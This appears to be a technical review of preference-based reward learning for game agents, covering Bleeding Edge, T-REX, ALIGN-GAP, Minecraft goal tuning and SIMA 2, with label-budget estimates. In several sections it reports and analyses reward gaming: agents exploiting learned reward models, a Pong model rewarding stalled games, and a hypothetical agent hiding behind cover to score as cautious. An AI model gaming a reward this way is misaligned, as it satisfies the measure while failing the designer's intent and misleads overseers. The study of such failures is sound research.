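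These results make more sense if ease of training depends on how often the agent already shows the desired behavior from each starting point, rather than on how varied its play is overall. An agent that almost always goes right shows little variety, but it is easy to train to go right.

In their workshop paper, Jelley and colleagues conclude more broadly that each training stage makes the agent more specialized. This usually speeds up the next stage but can leave the agent less general and less able to handle unfamiliar situations. They call for more research on keeping behavior varied when data are limited or unbalanced.

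Jelley and colleagues balanced their selected runs by jumppad but do not mention balancing them by starting point. Before spending a day on reinforcement learning, a studio could check for gaps by counting how often the fine-tuned agent shows the desired behavior from each starting point, then add demonstrations from the neglected points. It could also raise the sampling temperature, which makes the agent choose less likely actions more often. The researchers left it at the default of 1 because the runs seemed varied enough for labeling.

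### No reported overoptimization

Jelley and colleagues call overoptimization a common failure at the reinforcement learning stage and list two remedies, a KL penalty and further rounds of comparisons that cover the exploiting behavior. They cite the language model Llama 2, whose developers used five successive versions of the reward model, as an example of repeated rounds. Jelley and colleagues kept their own reward model frozen but report no overoptimization in their agents. They also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary.

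The study's curves plot the success rate against the number of runs, which would reveal a collapse like those in three of the Atari games with frozen reward models. None occurred, so the reward models held up at least for one day of training. The study does not plot predicted reward against success, so smaller problems could have gone unnoticed. For instance, the predicted reward may have kept rising after the success rate leveled off. The curves also average over repeated training runs, which can hide a failure in one of them.

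The scores are scaled so that the best run in the reward model's training data counts as 1. A score well above 1 would be a simple warning sign that the agent had found something the reward model rated higher than any run in that data. Jelley and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

#### How hard the test was

The agent had little time to find an exploit because it took at most 960,000 steps, compared with 50 million in the Atari tests. The *Bleeding Edge* agents without preference fine-tuning needed most of their 600 updates to reach the left jumppad consistently, so their training ended about when a decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' language models could have begun.

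The task also required little change in the agent's behavior. An agent that goes left in 30% of its runs can go left in all of them with a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2 nats per run, if it otherwise plays as before. Picking the best of eight runs produces about the same divergence. The agent's actual divergence may have been larger, but the study doesn't report it.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was unnecessary because they trained only the last layers, which kept the policy from moving far. This is plausible, though training those layers was enough to change how often the agent went left from a third of the time to almost always. They did not test training the whole network, so a studio that does this may still need the penalty.

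Reaching a jumppad is also an unusually clear goal. It ends the run, and the agent receives a score only once, so it can't keep collecting reward by lingering in a promising place, as an Atari agent could. A run that times out ranks lowest. A playing style has no such endpoint. If a reward model learned to recognize cautious play by how often the character stops behind cover, an agent could raise its score by almost never leaving cover.

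The simulated preferences also avoided problems that human judgments can introduce. The rule that generated them was consistent, and the success rate directly measured its main criterion. A designer comparing runs in *Bleeding Edge* might favor one that heads toward the correct jumppad but stops short of it, creating a "reward pit" like those in the Atari experiments. The rule ranks such a run below one that reaches the wrong jumppad.

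Perhaps most important, the comparisons used runs from the same agent that then began reinforcement learning, and about a third of that agent's runs already ended at the left jumppad. As the agent went there more often, the reward model was still scoring behavior that was common in its training data. If an agent were trained toward a style it rarely showed at first, its runs would soon differ from those in the comparisons, and the reward model would score them less reliably.

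#### Where the reward model faced unfamiliar play

One of the two more demanding experiments trained the agent toward the right jumppad after preference fine-tuning. Only about three of the 1,000 training runs would have shown the agent going there from the right-hand side. From those starting points, the minimum KL divergence between the fine-tuned agent and one that always goes right is about 5.1 per run, comparable to picking the best of 450 runs. The reward model still guided the agent to the right jumppad.

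The pretrained agent was the other demanding test, because its play was more varied than the runs used to fit the reward model. Unlike many of the beginners in McKinney and colleagues' robot experiments, this weaker agent learned, and more accurate reward models again gave better results. Its final success may have been lower because of errors in the reward model or because it started out weaker.

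Training an agent with the reward models built on random features would have been a harder test, but the study describes no such agent. An agent can't always exploit a reward model, even a badly wrong one. If the random-feature model for the right jumppad did favor short runs from the bottom-left starting point, an agent trained with it could not have gained from the preference for that point, because it can't choose where it starts. It could have exploited the preference for short runs by running to the closest jumppad.

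A longer experiment could show whether the reward model eventually fails. Ten days of training on one machine would give the agent ten times as many runs to find an exploit, without more comparisons. Recording the predicted reward and the success rate from each starting point could also show whether the two diverge, and whether the cause is an error in the reward model or a behavior the agent never tries.

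## Rankings from recorded play, and tuning without a reward model

Jelley and colleagues got half a million comparisons from 1,000 runs because a rule could rank all the runs. A person can do something similar on a small scale by ranking a few recordings instead of judging thousands of clips. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this idea on eight Atari games with 12 recordings each. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward model to the ranking, then uses that model to train a new agent with no further feedback. The agent never imitates the recordings, so they don't need to include the player's actions.

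### Twelve ranked recordings per game

In the main experiment, the recordings came from an agent that Brown and colleagues trained on the game's own score. In most games they saved an episode after every 50 updates, so the 12 episodes show a weak player slowly improving. They also used the score to rank the episodes, so these preferences are simulated. Twelve episodes give 66 comparisons (12 × 11 / 2).

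To get more training data from the 66 comparisons, the program draws 6,000 pairs of excerpts, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labels the one from the better episode as preferred. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good episode can contain bad stretches. To limit the errors, the program never starts the excerpt from the better episode earlier than the other one. Otherwise it might pair the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one. In Enduro, short excerpts did not work at all, so the researchers used whole episodes with most of the frames removed.

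The new agent then trained for 50 million frames on rewards from the frozen reward model. The table shows its scores when the rankings came from the true score and when they came from people. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, so the table overstates the method's typical performance.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Pairs that people ranked correctly |
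|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With rankings by score, the agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. This required a reward model that gave sensible scores to play better than any in the recordings. Brown and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted and true totals for much stronger episodes, which agreed well in BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The Space Invaders image with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the recordings.

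In the other three games the predictions were less reliable. The Pong model learned to reward long games that neither side clearly won, similar to what happened with the 2017 Pong agent whose comparisons all came from the start of training. The Hero agent scored zero. The Q*bert agent did very well even though its reward model predicted the score poorly. It had found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which earns points and appears in none of the recordings. That behavior happened to raise both the predicted reward and the true score, so the agent's success is little evidence of how well the ranking conveyed the goal.

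T-REX also outscored the agents of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, although those agents were trained on far better recordings and thousands of simulated comparisons. It did worse in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so we can't attribute the difference in scores to the rankings alone.

### When people did the ranking

For the fourth column of the table, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched the same episodes in pairs and picked the better performance. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair, took the majority answer, and dropped pairs without a clear winner. That left 54 to 59 comparisons per game, from at least 396 answers.

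The agents trained on these rankings still beat the best recording in five games, but the accuracy of the rankings predicted poorly which games these would be. Workers ranked 63% of the BeamRider pairs correctly, and the resulting agent did as well as the one trained on a perfect ranking. The Enduro agent scored zero with a similar ranking accuracy of 59%. The BeamRider mistakes may have mostly involved nearly equal episodes, but the study does not break the errors down this way.

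A separate test used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by score. T-REX scored 6,869 in Q*bert, compared with 875 for the best novice, and 20,000 in Video Pinball, compared with 4,210. It also beat the best novice in Space Invaders. It failed in Ms. Pac-Man and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and a novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals at once.

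If the recorded player was learning, ranking the episodes may not require a judge. On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked episodes by date, counting later ones as better, and mostly got results comparable to those from the true ranking. They did not try this on Atari. A studio with dated recordings of the same players could easily rank them this way, though an experienced player may change style over time without getting better.

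### Human play as the winning side of every pair

In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented ALIGN-GAP, which counts every stretch of human play as better than every stretch of the agent's, so no one has to rank them. Ibarz and colleagues had added automatic comparisons of this kind to human judgments, but ALIGN-GAP uses only automatic ones. The method is meant for agents that already play well but not like people, so training starts with 5 million steps of reinforcement learning on the game's own reward, with no imitation stage. A designer might want such an agent to play like a cautious beginner, or like someone who cares mainly about collecting achievements.

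The reward model is a transformer that reads a 64-step stretch of play, including the actions, and gives it one score. The program trains the model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of stretches, one from the recordings and one from the agent.

Using this score directly as the agent's new reward often made the agent much worse. On one simulated robot, where the recorded style earned a return of 105, the retrained agent's return fell to about zero. Liu and colleagues blame the abrupt change of goal, which makes the agent forget what it had learned. The agent may also have exploited the frozen reward model. They don't plot predicted reward against a true measure during training, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations from their results.

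ALIGN-GAP changes the reward in two ways. It first subtracts what the original agent would have earned:

$$R_{\text{calibrated}}(\tau) = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$$

Here $\tau$ is a stretch of the current agent's play, and $\tau'$ is the same stretch with each action replaced by the one the original agent would have chosen in that situation. If the reward model scores $\tau$ at 3.0 and $\tau'$ at 2.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.5. The agent gets no extra reward for habits that the original agent already shared with the recorded players, so the reward concentrates on what it still has to learn.

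The method then moves gradually from the game's reward to the calibrated one:

$$R_{\text{curriculum}} = (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{game}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a million further steps. An exponential schedule worked about as well on the one robot where Liu and colleagues tried it. They also prove that, by a standard measure of distance between rewards, the blended reward's distance from the game's reward, averaged over the schedule, is at most two thirds of the calibrated reward's distance. This supports the idea of a gentler transition, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's final behavior, because the agent still ends up training on the calibrated reward alone.

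### What ALIGN-GAP's agents learned to resemble

The tests covered 21 tasks: four styles of movement on each of three simulated robots, and three styles of play in each of the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Alien. The method had only ten recorded episodes for each style.

The recorded play in these 21 tasks probably did not come from people. In the robot tasks, the "human" was another agent, trained on a reward with different weights for staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. The Atari episodes came from Google's Atari Replay Datasets, which appear to be logs of DQN agents in training, although Liu and colleagues describe them as human play. They used a clustering program to sort the episodes into three styles per game. The preferences in all 21 tasks are simulated in the sense used here, because a rule determined the winner of each pair and no judge looked at the play.

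The main measure was the gap between the aligned agent's average game score and that of the recordings. On 17 of the 21 tasks, eight of them in Atari, ALIGN-GAP had the smallest gap of the methods compared. In the table, cells with three numbers give one for each style. A positive gap means the agent still outscored the recordings.

| Game | Original agent's score | Recordings' scores | Gap when the reward model is used directly | Gap with ALIGN-GAP |
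|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,252 | 148, 207, 522 | 510, 462, 116 | 134, 132, 54 |
| Space Invaders | 656 | 228, 431, 556 | 197, 60, −73 | 52, 96, 36 |
| Alien | 3,069 | 460, 740, 982 | 178, 147, 136 | 56, 37, 42 |

The agent's score fell a long way toward that of the recordings but sometimes stayed well above it, and for the first Pac-Man style it was still almost twice as high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a matching score is weak evidence of a matching style, since an agent can reach 460 points in many ways. For Space Invaders they therefore include example pictures of the invaders left at the end of a game. One recorded style cleared particular columns and another cleared the left side of the screen. The aligned agents left similar patterns in these examples, but the pictures don't show how often they did so over many games.

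The robots allow a better test, because the reward that trained the stand-in player can also measure how close each agent came to that player. By this measure, ALIGN-GAP ranked first of nine agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average rank of 1.3. The average worsened to 2.9 without the subtraction and to 5.4 without the gradual schedule, so most of the benefit came from the schedule. People's evaluations of the agents' movements largely agreed with these rankings (correlation 0.87).

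Starting from a trained agent also helped. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward model and recordings ended further from the target score than ALIGN-GAP's agent on 10 of the 12 robot tasks, although it trained for 6 million steps, as many as ALIGN-GAP's two stages combined.

### Whether people prefer humanlike play

A rule that always favors human play teaches the reward model to recognize who is playing. With unlimited data, the score that minimizes the loss is, apart from a constant,

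$$R(\tau) = \log \frac{p_{\text{human}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}$$

where the two probabilities say how often people and the original agent produce the stretch of play $\tau$. A stretch that people produce four times as often as the agent gets a score of 1.39, whatever happens in it. If beginners often fall into a pit that the agent avoids, falling into the pit scores well.

A designer may want this from a practice opponent that should make believable mistakes. A judge's preference differs because it can favor play that is rare among people or that nobody has recorded. For example, a player may prefer a teammate who never abandons the group, even if most human teammates do. In ALIGN-GAP, the designer exercises judgment only by choosing the recordings. Choosing ten episodes by achievement hunters expresses a preference for that style, just as Jelley and colleagues expressed a preference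 by choosing 300 successful runs. But the designer can't indicate which habits within those episodes matter.

The formula also shows how an agent could overshoot. Suppose people take the left path 60% of the time and the original agent takes it 30% of the time. Going left then scores $\log 2$, or 0.69, and going elsewhere scores $\log(0.4/0.7)$, or −0.56. An agent that maximizes only this score goes left every time, which is less humanlike than going left 60% of the time. A KL penalty of weight 1 toward the original agent would correct this exactly. The best policy would then go left with probability proportional to 0.3 × 2 and elsewhere with probability proportional to 0.7 × 0.57, which gives 60% and 40%. ALIGN-GAP's reward contains no such penalty, and matching average scores would not reveal the problem.

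### Tuning the goal of a Minecraft agent

T-REX and ALIGN-GAP need reinforcement learning and a reward model. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) does without both. It starts with two Minecraft agents pretrained by imitation, GROOT and STEVE-1, which take an instruction as well as the screen image. The agent converts the instruction into a list of numbers, called the goal, and the policy network chooses actions to suit that goal. These agents are sensitive to how the goal is given, and an instruction that seems clear to a person may produce poor play. The method adjusts only the goal's 512 numbers and leaves the policy's 86 million weights unchanged.

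One round has three steps.

1. The agent plays the task many times with a goal taken from an ordinary instruction.
2. The program sets aside the best and worst trajectories as preferred and rejected. The settings list 180 of each, while an appendix mentions 150.
3. Training adjusts the goal so that the policy becomes more likely to take the actions in the preferred trajectories and less likely to take those in the rejected ones.

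The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from language models. For a preferred trajectory $w$ and a rejected one $l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(w \mid g)}{\pi(w \mid g_{\text{ref}})} - \log\frac{\pi(l \mid g)}{\pi(l \mid g_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $g$ is the new goal, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the original one, $\pi(w \mid g)$ the product of the probabilities of all the actions in $w$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a change in log-probability where the reward model's score would stand. At the start the two goals are the same, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new goal raises the log-probability of the preferred trajectory by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, $\Delta$ is 3. With the value of 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues chose for $\beta$, the loss falls to 0.15.

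Most of the preferences were simulated by using the game's reward for each task to pick the best and worst trajectories. Across 17 short tasks, such as collecting wood or crafting a table, performance rose by an average of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. Tasks that the agents almost never completed before raise these averages considerably, because a rise from 1.2% to 7.4% success counts as an improvement of 517%. GROOT's median improvement was 34%.

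On the wood task, Zhao and colleagues tuned five different starting instructions, and each then beat the best hand-picked one, so the gains did not come only from repairing badly chosen instructions. Repeating the process with fresh play from the tuned agent kept improving performance for up to three rounds. On a longer task, in which a separate planning program chose GROOT's next step, tuning raised success at the hardest of five crafting goals from 37.8% to 64.9%.

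For one task, climbing a hill step by step, people ranked the play and supplied 40 preferred and 40 rejected trajectories. Judges then compared the agents, giving TrueSkill ratings of 24.8 for the original, 25.4 after full fine-tuning and 26.0 after goal tuning. Each rating has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so these differences are only weak evidence that the method works with human judgments.

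### Goal tuning against full fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also used the same preferences and the same loss to train all of GROOT's weights. They tested both versions of the agent on six tasks, in the three game settings used for training and in three new ones with a different landscape, starting point or tool. The results for two of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task and setting | Original | All weights trained | Only the goal trained |
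|---|---|---|---|
| Mining obsidian, training settings | 42.0% | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| Mining obsidian, new settings | 4.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Pumpkin task, training settings | 48.3% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Pumpkin task, new settings | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |

In the training settings, full fine-tuning did better on three tasks, goal tuning did better on two, and they tied on one. In the new settings, goal tuning led on all six, by an average of 13.4%. The researchers explain that full fine-tuning adjusts 86 million weights, enough to memorize details of a few landscapes, while goal tuning adjusts only 512 numbers, which limits it to selecting among behaviors the agent already has. With 500 test runs per result, most of the gaps on individual tasks in the new settings are small enough to be chance, so the case for goal tuning depends on its having led on all six. Training an intermediate number of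 weights may work as well. LoRA, a common method that trained 393,000 weights here, beat both methods on the obsidian task, with 71.2% in the training settings and 10.6% in the new ones.

The rejected trajectories mattered. When the agent imitated only the preferred ones, its success at mining obsidian dropped from 42.0% to 18.2%, and results on the other three tasks tested this way changed little. Zhao and colleagues argue that imitation doesn't teach the agent to avoid common but poor behavior. That explains the lack of improvement, but not so large a drop. In *Bleeding Edge*, imitating the highest-scoring fifth of the agent's runs had worked well, perhaps because those runs clearly differed from the rest by ending at the right jumppad.

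Like reinforcement learning toward the right jumppad, goal tuning requires an agent that already succeeds sometimes. STEVE-1 never completed two of the 17 tasks in the training settings before tuning, and it still never completed them afterward. The method also requires an agent that accepts a goal, and the *Bleeding Edge* agent does not. With an agent that does, a studio could keep one small list of numbers for each playing style and switch between styles without retraining.

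Without a separate reward model, experimenters have no predicted score to monitor for overoptimization. The policy can still overfit to incidental features of the chosen trajectories, as the weaker results of full fine-tuning in new settings suggest. Experimenters can detect this only by testing the agent in situations where no preferences were collected.

### Rewards in the large game agents of 2025 and 2026

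The largest recent game agents learn mainly from recorded play, and human comparisons have a small role in the agents whose training is described most clearly. *NitroGen* describes large-scale behavior cloning, which uses no reward. Its developers automatically extracted players' actions from public videos, so the recordings required no new work from players.

It is less clear whether two other agents use any reward after the imitation stage. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, reports pretraining on more than 500 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide data, from game play, other computer tasks and general material. It attributes its results to this scale and to using the same keyboard and mouse actions everywhere, and does not list preference learning among the causes. *Lumine* centers on *Genshin Impact*, a game that mixes exploration, combat,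 puzzles and conversation over hundreds of hours. No single score covers all of that, so human comparisons could be useful.

*SIMA 2* gives the fullest account of its rewards, including where the tasks with program-checked results came from. Paid participants explored random game states and suggested many of these tasks. To get more, the team ran the checking programs over the human recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, then paired each moment with a game state shortly before it. They removed tasks that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

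The experiment with Gemini as the judge used *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's earlier training. Gemini scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against written criteria, which covered finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. Human comparisons were used only to adjust the wording of the criteria until Gemini's scores agreed with people's choices on a small set of recorded pairs. The comparisons did not train a reward model, so a few could influence the reward for any number of tasks.

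Over several rounds of training on a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, the agent's scores rose above 50 on every task and in some cases exceeded those of recorded human players. The same Gemini judge produced both the reward and these scores, so the rise alone can't show whether people would also have thought the later attempts were better.

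## How many comparisons each study needed

The number of labels is a poor measure of how much human work a reward model takes. Brown and colleagues used at most 66 comparisons per Atari game and the Playhouse team used over five million marks, but a mark is one click, while a comparison covers two whole episodes. The table therefore also lists labeling time. Where a rule supplied the labels, the time is an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

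Most rows show how many labels a study used, which may be far more than it needed. Of these studies, only Christiano et al., Ibarz et al. and Jelley et al. trained agents with several different numbers of labels.

| Study | Starting agent | What was compared | Number | Labels | Labeling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari scores | Untrained | Clips of 1.7 seconds | 5,500 per game | Human | About 5 hours | Close to simulated labels in most games; failed in Q*bert |
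| Christiano and colleagues, driving level in Enduro | Untrained | Clips of 1.7 seconds | About 1,300 | Human (the researchers) | About 1 hour | Stayed level with other cars for much of the episode |
| Ibarz and colleagues, full schedule | Imitation of 12 to 84 minutes of play | Clips of 1.7 seconds | 6,800 per game | Simulated, plus one human run per game | 9 hours | Simulated labels beat imitation in eight of nine games |
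| Ibarz and colleagues, smallest schedule | Same | Clips of 1.7 seconds | 1,133 per game | Simulated | 1.5 hours | Beat imitation in about seven of nine games |
| Brown and colleagues | Untrained | Whole episodes | 66 per game, or 54 to 59 from people | Both | At least 396 answers per game | Beat the best recording in seven of eight games, or five with human labels |
| KAIROS, in Milani and colleagues | VPT | Videos of task attempts, up to 3 to 12 minutes | Not reported | Human | At most 10 hours for four tasks | Slightly below plain imitation |
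| Abramson and colleagues, all tasks | Imitation of 2.94 years of play | Moments within a five-minute episode | 5,104,000 marks | Human | About 6,000 hours | People rated 89% of interactions successful |
| Abramson and colleagues, towers | Same | Same | Marks on 55,000, then 121,000 episodes | Human | About 900, then 2,000 hours | Success rose from 28% to 57%, then 72% |
| Jelley and colleagues, smallest set | Imitation of 9,875 hours, then 300 runs | Runs of up to 10 seconds | About 100, from 15 runs | Simulated | Under 1 hour | Reached the left jumppad consistently |
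| Jelley and colleagues, largest set | Same | Same | About 500,000, from 1,000 runs | Simulated | 2,800 hours pair by pair | Reached either jumppad almost every time, after preference fine-tuning |

The Playhouse times assume that a rater skims each five-minute episode in one minute.

### From comparisons to hours

Ibarz and colleagues counted labeling time at 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels take 9.1 hours and 1,133 take 1.5. Recording the demonstrations took another 12 to 84 minutes per game. In Q*bert, 1,133 labels plus demonstrations took about 2.9 hours of human time and produced a better agent than 9.1 hours of labeling without demonstrations. The researchers say that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for the same performance.

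Longer recordings take more time to compare. Christiano and colleagues contrast their method, in which people compared short clips, with earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, in which people compared whole trajectories. The clip method used about 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

The Minecraft contest, by contrast, left time for few comparisons. Ten hours of feedback split equally among four tasks gives 2.5 hours per task. If every video runs to its time limit and the judge watches the two videos in a pair one after the other, that is enough time for 25 comparisons of cave searches or six of house building.

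### How much 15 ranked runs can teach

Fifteen ranked runs in *Bleeding Edge* give 105 pairs, but these are not 105 separate judgments. If run A beats run B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and the third comparison adds nothing. Information theory measures the overlap in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Fifteen runs can stand in $15!$ orders, about 1.3 trillion, so a full ranking carries at most

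$$\log_2(15!) \approx 40 \text{ bits}$$

By the same formula, the 500,000 comparisons from 1,000 runs carry at most about 8,500 bits, or about 0.017 bits each on average. The 66 comparisons from Brown and colleagues' 12 recordings carry at most about 29 bits.

More than half of the 40 bits concern speed. Suppose that five of the 15 runs reach the chosen jumppad, eight reach another and two reach none. Sorting the runs into these groups takes about 17 bits, and ordering them by length within each group takes the remaining 23. A designer who cares only about the destination could skip the ordering by length.

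A person could rank all the runs without judging all 105 pairs. They would insert the runs one at a time into a sorted list, repeatedly comparing each new run with the middle run of the remaining range. This takes at most 45 comparisons, or 15 minutes if watching two runs takes 20 seconds.

Jelley and colleagues' estimate that 100 comparisons take less than an hour should therefore hold even for a judge who rewatches both runs for every pair.

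Jelley and colleagues overstate the benefit of ranking several runs at once. They count a ranking of five runs as ten comparisons worth ten bits, or 2 bits per run watched. Judging separate pairs gives 0.5 bits per run, so they claim a fourfold improvement. But some of the ten comparisons follow from the others, so a strict ranking of five carries only $\log_2(5!) \approx 6.9$ bits, or 1.4 per run, which is an improvement of 2.8 times. Even this assumes that the judge can remember all five runs after watching each once. The researchers acknowledge that the extra mental effort may add errors.

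Because the comparisons overlap, their result also doesn't show how well 100 unrelated comparisons would work. Those would cover 200 runs instead of 15 and could provide up to 100 bits of information for about the same watching time.

### An accurate reward model is not yet a good agent

In *Bleeding Edge*, reward models trained on about 100 comparisons were similarly accurate for both jumppads. However, agents learned to go right reliably only after preference fine-tuning, which needed no new labels.

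An agent's performance doesn't always match the accuracy of its reward model. Tien and colleagues' robots failed with highly accurate reward models, while Ibarz and colleagues' Enduro agent drove well with a poorly fitted one.

In an appendix, Ibarz and colleagues show that an agent's score can be only loosely related to the number of labels. They list scores for agents trained on simulated labels without demonstrations, using either their own learning algorithm (DQN) or the policy-gradient method of the 2017 study.

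| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

In Q*bert, agents trained with extra labels scored lower under one algorithm and much higher under the other. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each figure comes from only about three runs. Still, the number of comparisons a game needed depended on how the agent learned.

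The results were more regular for the simulated robots in Christiano and colleagues' study. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

### Whether the agent already shows the behavior

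A judge can prefer the desired behavior only if it appears in the recordings. The fine-tuned *Bleeding Edge* agent reached the left jumppad in about 30% of its runs, so a set of 15 runs would almost always include an example. An agent trained from scratch on the 300 selected runs got there less than 10% of the time. Even at 10%, about one in five sets of 15 runs would include no example. To see five examples on average, a judge would need 17 runs from the fine-tuned agent and at least 50 from the other.

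Jelley and colleagues expected pretrained agents to cope better with small sets of comparisons for this reason. They trained their from-scratch agents only with reward models built on 500,000 comparisons, so they did not test this expectation. The best direct evidence comes from Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues varied both the demonstrations and the number of labels.

The reward model's initial features also affect how many comparisons it needs, as the test against random features in *Bleeding Edge* showed. On Atari, Ibarz and colleagues started the reward model from a network trained to classify photographs, but this saved only a few labels in a few games, perhaps because photographs have too little in common with Atari screens.

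### How simple the preference is

Picking one of three jumppads takes only 1.6 bits of information if the reward model can already recognize all three. It uses the other comparisons to learn to recognize them and to measure speed. If a playing style depends on many features, the model must also learn from the comparisons how much each one counts.

Some of the behaviors that needed the fewest human comparisons were single actions that are easy to see. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one to run on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted. It is plausible that simpler preferences need fewer comparisons, but no study measured this by making the preference more complicated while keeping the game, agent and judge the same.

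### Wrong answers

If a judge errs at random in a fraction $\epsilon$ of comparisons, each answer carries at most

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits, leaving ties aside. The contractors in the 2018 study erred in 5% to 10% of cases, which gives 0.71 to 0.53 bits per answer. An hour of 750 labels then carries 400 to 540 bits, in line with the researchers' own estimate of a few hundred. To convey as much as a perfect judge, such a person would have to make 1.4 to 1.9 times as many comparisons.

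The 2017 results fall within that range. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, a ratio of 1.7, though human labeling mistakes may not be the only cause of the difference. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient as simulated ones, except on one task where they did significantly better.

Ibarz and colleagues varied the rate of labeling errors and found that, at human error rates, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. Their Pong agents needed very few simulated labels but improved significantly when the number of human labels doubled from 3,400 to 6,800. People may therefore need to provide more labels than experiments with simulated preferences suggest. When judges consistently prefer something other than a higher true score, as some did in Pong, more labels from them will not bring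 the agent's score up to the level reached with simulated labels.

### Rare events

If one clip in 100 shows the agent scoring, 98% of random pairs contain no score, and the simulated judge declares them ties. Only about 135 of 6,800 comparisons would then include a score, compared with about 2,400 if one clip in five showed one.

Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. Ties never made up a large majority of comparisons in their Atari games, though they were much more frequent in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The jumppad rule avoids ties almost entirely, since every run has an outcome and a length.

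### Keeping up with the agent

The timing of labels can matter as much as their number. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents with about the usual number of simulated labels but collected them all before training began, and the agents did poorly.

In both Atari studies, the rate of online labeling fell roughly in proportion to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far in millions. Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,300 labels over 50 million steps. On this schedule, about 2,900 of them would come in the first 10 million steps and only about 1,600 in the last 25 million, though the judge must still be available until the end.

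In *Bleeding Edge*, one batch was enough for a goal close to what the agent already did. The Playhouse team expects to need new labels as the agent changes. Abramson and colleagues did not isolate how the amount of data affects performance, and they call for further research on it.

### Differences that no single study tested

The smallest successful set in *Bleeding Edge* had about a tenth as many comparisons as the smallest Atari schedule. Pretraining on 9,875 hours of play may explain some of this difference, but so may the *Bleeding Edge* agent's ten-second task, single score per run, frozen features and different learning algorithm. Success also meant reaching a jumppad in *Bleeding Edge*, whereas the Atari agents had to outscore imitation over a long game.

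The Playhouse total is even harder to compare, because the Playhouse agent had to handle almost any request and people provided all the labels. One experiment could separate some of these causes. It would take *Bleeding Edge* agents with different amounts of pretraining and train each on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, labelled first by the rule and then by a person.
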